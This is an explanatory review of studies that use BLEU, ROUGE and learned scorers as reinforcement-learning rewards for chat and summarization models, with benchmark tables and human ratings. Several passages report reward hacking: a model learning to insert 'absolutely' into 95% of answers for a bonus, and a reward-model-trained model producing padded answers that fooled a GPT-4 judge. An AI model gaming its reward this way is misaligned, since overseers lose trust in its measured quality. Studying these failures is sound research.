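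| Prompts used for training | Score after training on BLEU |
|---|---|
| Hardest | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.7 |
| Medium | 38.8 |
| Easiest | 33.4 |

The hardest prompts probably include many on which the model initially fails completely. In one example from the benchmarks, a user asks for headlines about renewable energy, and the untrained model writes about counting fruit in a data table. Almost any on-topic answer will overlap more with the reference than that. BLEU may therefore work best when a group contains both complete failures and reasonable attempts, because separating the two doesn't require identifying the best of several good answers.

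The selection of prompts did not put the reward model at a disadvantage. With the 5,000 prompts on which the reward model itself gave the lowest scores, the average result was about the same for Qwen2.5 7B, slightly lower for a 3B version, and 3.8 points lower for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Benchmark results

The four benchmarks were MT-Bench (80 multi-part questions), two versions of ArenaHard (500 difficult user prompts each) and WildBench (1,024 user prompts). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers. Chang and colleagues trained each starting model in three ways, using the same 5,000 prompts: with BLEU as the reward, with rewards from the 8B reward model, and by imitation. They also trained the Qwen models on random scores to check whether reinforcement learning would help regardless of the reward.

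| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as with a reward | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

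BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's improvement on the 7B Qwen model and 61% on the 3B model. The remaining gap on the 7B model came entirely from MT-Bench, the smallest benchmark, where BLEU trailed by 6 points. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, though both improved the model only a little. The gains from BLEU were real, since the random reward did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one.

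Whether BLEU improves on imitation is less clear. With one pass through the data, imitation did worse than BLEU on both Qwen models, but with only an eighth as many updates. With an equal number of updates, it beat BLEU on both and practically tied on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be completely fair. Still, anyone with good references can use imitation instead, without having the model generate eight answers per prompt. The results show that BLEU is a workable reward, but they don't establish that this is the best way to use references.

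Models trained on BLEU did not consistently score lower than those trained on the reward model on WildBench's creative prompts, where a single reference might be expected to hurt most because many different answers are good. The 7B model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model. The smaller Qwen model scored 3 points lower with BLEU, and Llama scored 3 points higher.

### People's judgments and factual accuracy

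Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers by the BLEU-trained and reward-trained versions of the 7B model on 120 prompts, 30 from each benchmark. They had not helped set up the test and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

These shares count ties in BLEU's favor, so outright wins are a fairer comparison. According to the paper's other figures, the reward-trained model won 96 of the 240 judgments outright. Both annotators named a winner on only 63 of the 120 prompts, so at least 57 judgments were ties and BLEU won at most 87 outright. The two models are about equal, as Chang and colleagues conclude, and the reward model's slight advantage could easily be due to chance.

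Training on BLEU did not produce the fragments that Paulus and colleagues got from training on ROUGE in 2017, but the new models did overuse stock openings. The 7B model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references open with that word. The version trained with a reward model began 35% of its answers with "Sure!", so overlap is not the cause. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies a tendency already present in Qwen.

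The BLEU-trained model was also somewhat more accurate. An automatic tool split answers into claims and checked them by web search. Its score reflects both the share of claims that were supported and whether the answer contained enough supported claims. On two sets of long-answer questions, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 and 54.2, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the reward-trained model. On a third set they were level. The first two sets had only 100 questions each, so these differences are uncertain.

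### What changed since 2020

Stiennon and colleagues found that selecting summaries by ROUGE soon stopped helping. The 2025 experiment differs from theirs in its references, text length, starting models, task, judges and amount of optimization. It tests some of these differences separately, but not others.

Only the references received a detailed test. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources:

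| References | Score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3, partly human-written | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| *Reward model, for comparison* | *44.1* |

References do not need to come from a strong model. Those by Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, worked almost as well as Claude's. Gemini is much stronger than Llama, but its references were useless for training. A likely reason is their length, which averaged 670 tokens, while the model being trained could write at most 512. The sources that agreed best with chatbot users also did not reliably produce the best training results. The correlation was 0.34, which means little with only five sources.

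Model-written references are cheap. Generating references with Claude for all 50,000 prompts cost $237, or about half a cent each, while the freelancers who wrote news summaries in 2023 earned $4 per summary.

The references were better than what the starting model could write, which probably matters more. Imitating them raised the 7B model's score by up to 11.5 points. In 2020, by contrast, labelers often preferred the models' summaries to the references.

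The role of the starting model is less clear. Llama had seen few instructions before, so Chang and colleagues first trained it to imitate all 50,000 references. The same training made the Qwen models worse. Because the three models also differ in size and developer, the results do not show how capable a model must be for BLEU to be useful.

The experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of the task. The 2020 summaries had at most 48 tokens, while these answers could have ten times as many. A longer text has more places to match the reference, so a single chance match affects the score less. Instructions also often have a required format or a factual answer, which word overlap can detect. Only about 2% of the Chatbot Arena prompts that Chang and colleagues sorted by type were requests for a summary, and they report no separate result for these.

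The amount of optimization may explain much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 results. Selecting summaries by ROUGE improved them then too, as long as the researchers chose from few samples. Chang and colleagues trained their 2025 models for one pass through 5,000 prompts and did not continue until quality fell. Even so, performance with BLEU may have peaked early. Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered the 7B model's score from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU, but raised it from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. These are single training runs, so the difference may be noise.

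A model trained with GRPO can quickly learn to exploit a flaw in its reward. In a test for *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a bonus for every answer containing the word "absolutely". Within 100 steps, the share of answers containing the word rose from 3% to 95%. The BLEU-trained models took 1,250 smaller steps without a comparable collapse, so BLEU probably has no flaw as easy to find in this setting. It may still have subtler flaws that take longer to exploit.

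### A learned scorer against ROUGE-L

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported much worse results for overlap rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with PrefBERT, a scorer they had trained. Like BLEURT, PrefBERT reads the reference and the candidate together. It has 150 million parameters and learned from about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an answer and a rating $s$ from 1 to 5. Training minimizes the squared difference between its output and $(s-1)/4$, so its scores lie between 0 and 1.

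The researchers used each score as a GRPO reward to train two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They also tried a 3-billion-parameter reward model that needs no reference. The roughly 29,500 training prompts came from three datasets with long answers: ELI5 (questions and answers from Reddit), Alpaca (instructions answered by an older OpenAI model) and LongForm (passages from web documents paired with matching instructions).

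GPT-4 rated the answers to about 3,300 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts in total. The table shows the average ratings.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
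| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Imitation | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated both models worse after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward, and better after training with PrefBERT. The human ratings are less decisive. People gave a 4 or 5 to 51% of the answers produced after PrefBERT training, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L, but PrefBERT's overall rating is only 0.05 points higher. That rating, 3.36, looks like an error because it is lower than PrefBERT's rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Weighting the datasets equally gives 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L, a lead of 0.35 points.

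Training with the reward model produced answers that human raters liked less than those from training with ROUGE-L. By step 60, the 3B model trained with the reward model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 still rated these answers highly, but people found them wordy. This is over-optimization of a learned reward, and GPT-4's ratings alone would not have revealed it.

Overlap rewards worked in *BLEUBERI* but failed here, most likely because the references here were poor. Imitating them lowered the 3B model's GPT-4 rating by one point, while imitating the Tulu 3 references improved the Qwen models. Unlike in *BLEUBERI*, Li, Chang and colleagues started with models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, which left less to learn from a casual Reddit answer, and they did not select hard prompts.

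PrefBERT used the same references and still improved the models, so a reference can be useful even if its wording is not worth copying. Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L failed because its scores hardly rose during training, which may indicate a weak signal. Small differences in score cannot fully explain the failure, because GRPO rescales them within each group. Ranking the answers poorly would harm training more.

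### Other comparisons

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compared the BLEU-trained models that Chang and colleagues released with models trained on a different reward model, and the BLEU-trained models scored lower on average. Across four benchmarks of chat and creative writing, the BLEU-trained version of Llama averaged 11.6, compared with 24.0 for its competitor. The BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B trailed by at least 10 points on average, though it scored higher on the newer version of ArenaHard. The competing models had also learned to plan before answering and had trained on different prompts, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

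Overlap rewards can also raise one overlap score while lowering others. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about recordings, using BLEU, METEOR or one of three ROUGE scores as the reward. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, but usually lowered scores on the rest. The BLEU reward gave the best average score, but an average of overlap scores doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

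### Overlap rewards for summarization with GRPO

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, used ROUGE as a GRPO reward for summarization itself. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on Multi-News, where each summary covers several news articles, and Multi-XScience, where the model reads the abstracts of scientific papers and writes a paragraph on related work.

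They compared ROUGE with a topic reward that needs no reference. It uses a larger Qwen model to list the main topics of the sources and the summary, and measures how well the two lists match. Every version trained with a reward also received a bonus for writing close to a target length, which blocks the easiest way to raise ROUGE, writing more. In the table, ROUGE is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and similarity compares language-model vectors of the summary and the reference.

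| Training | Multi-News: ROUGE | Similarity | Multi-XScience: ROUGE | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 0.721 | 11.2 | 0.637 |
| Imitation | 23.2 | 0.813 | 17.7 | 0.750 |
| ROUGE reward | 21.6 | 0.802 | 17.4 | 0.755 |
| Topic reward | 20.2 | 0.798 | 13.9 | 0.741 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 23.4 | 0.823 | 17.7 | 0.765 |
| General reward model | 15.6 | 0.706 | 10.3 | 0.622 |

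Training on ROUGE improved the similarity scores as well as ROUGE, so the gains did not come only from meaningless word matches. But imitation reached a higher ROUGE than training on ROUGE did on both datasets. The reward model did badly, but it was a small model for general conversation, unlike the 2020 reward models, which were trained on choices between summaries.

GPT-4.1 compared some of these systems on 100 examples per dataset, judging each pair in both orders. On Multi-News, it chose the topic reward over imitation 60.5% of the time, and the combined topic and ROUGE rewards over imitation 74.5% of the time. This suggests that ROUGE can help as part of a reward. On Multi-XScience, adding ROUGE made no clear difference (86.5% without it and 84.5% with it).

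Li, Xu and colleagues did not include the model trained on ROUGE without the topic reward in these comparisons, so it is unknown whether its summaries were any better to read. Their results for imitation are a reason not to assume that a higher ROUGE score means a better summary. On Multi-XScience, imitation raised ROUGE from 11.2 to 17.7, but GPT-4.1 preferred the summaries from before training 80% of the time.
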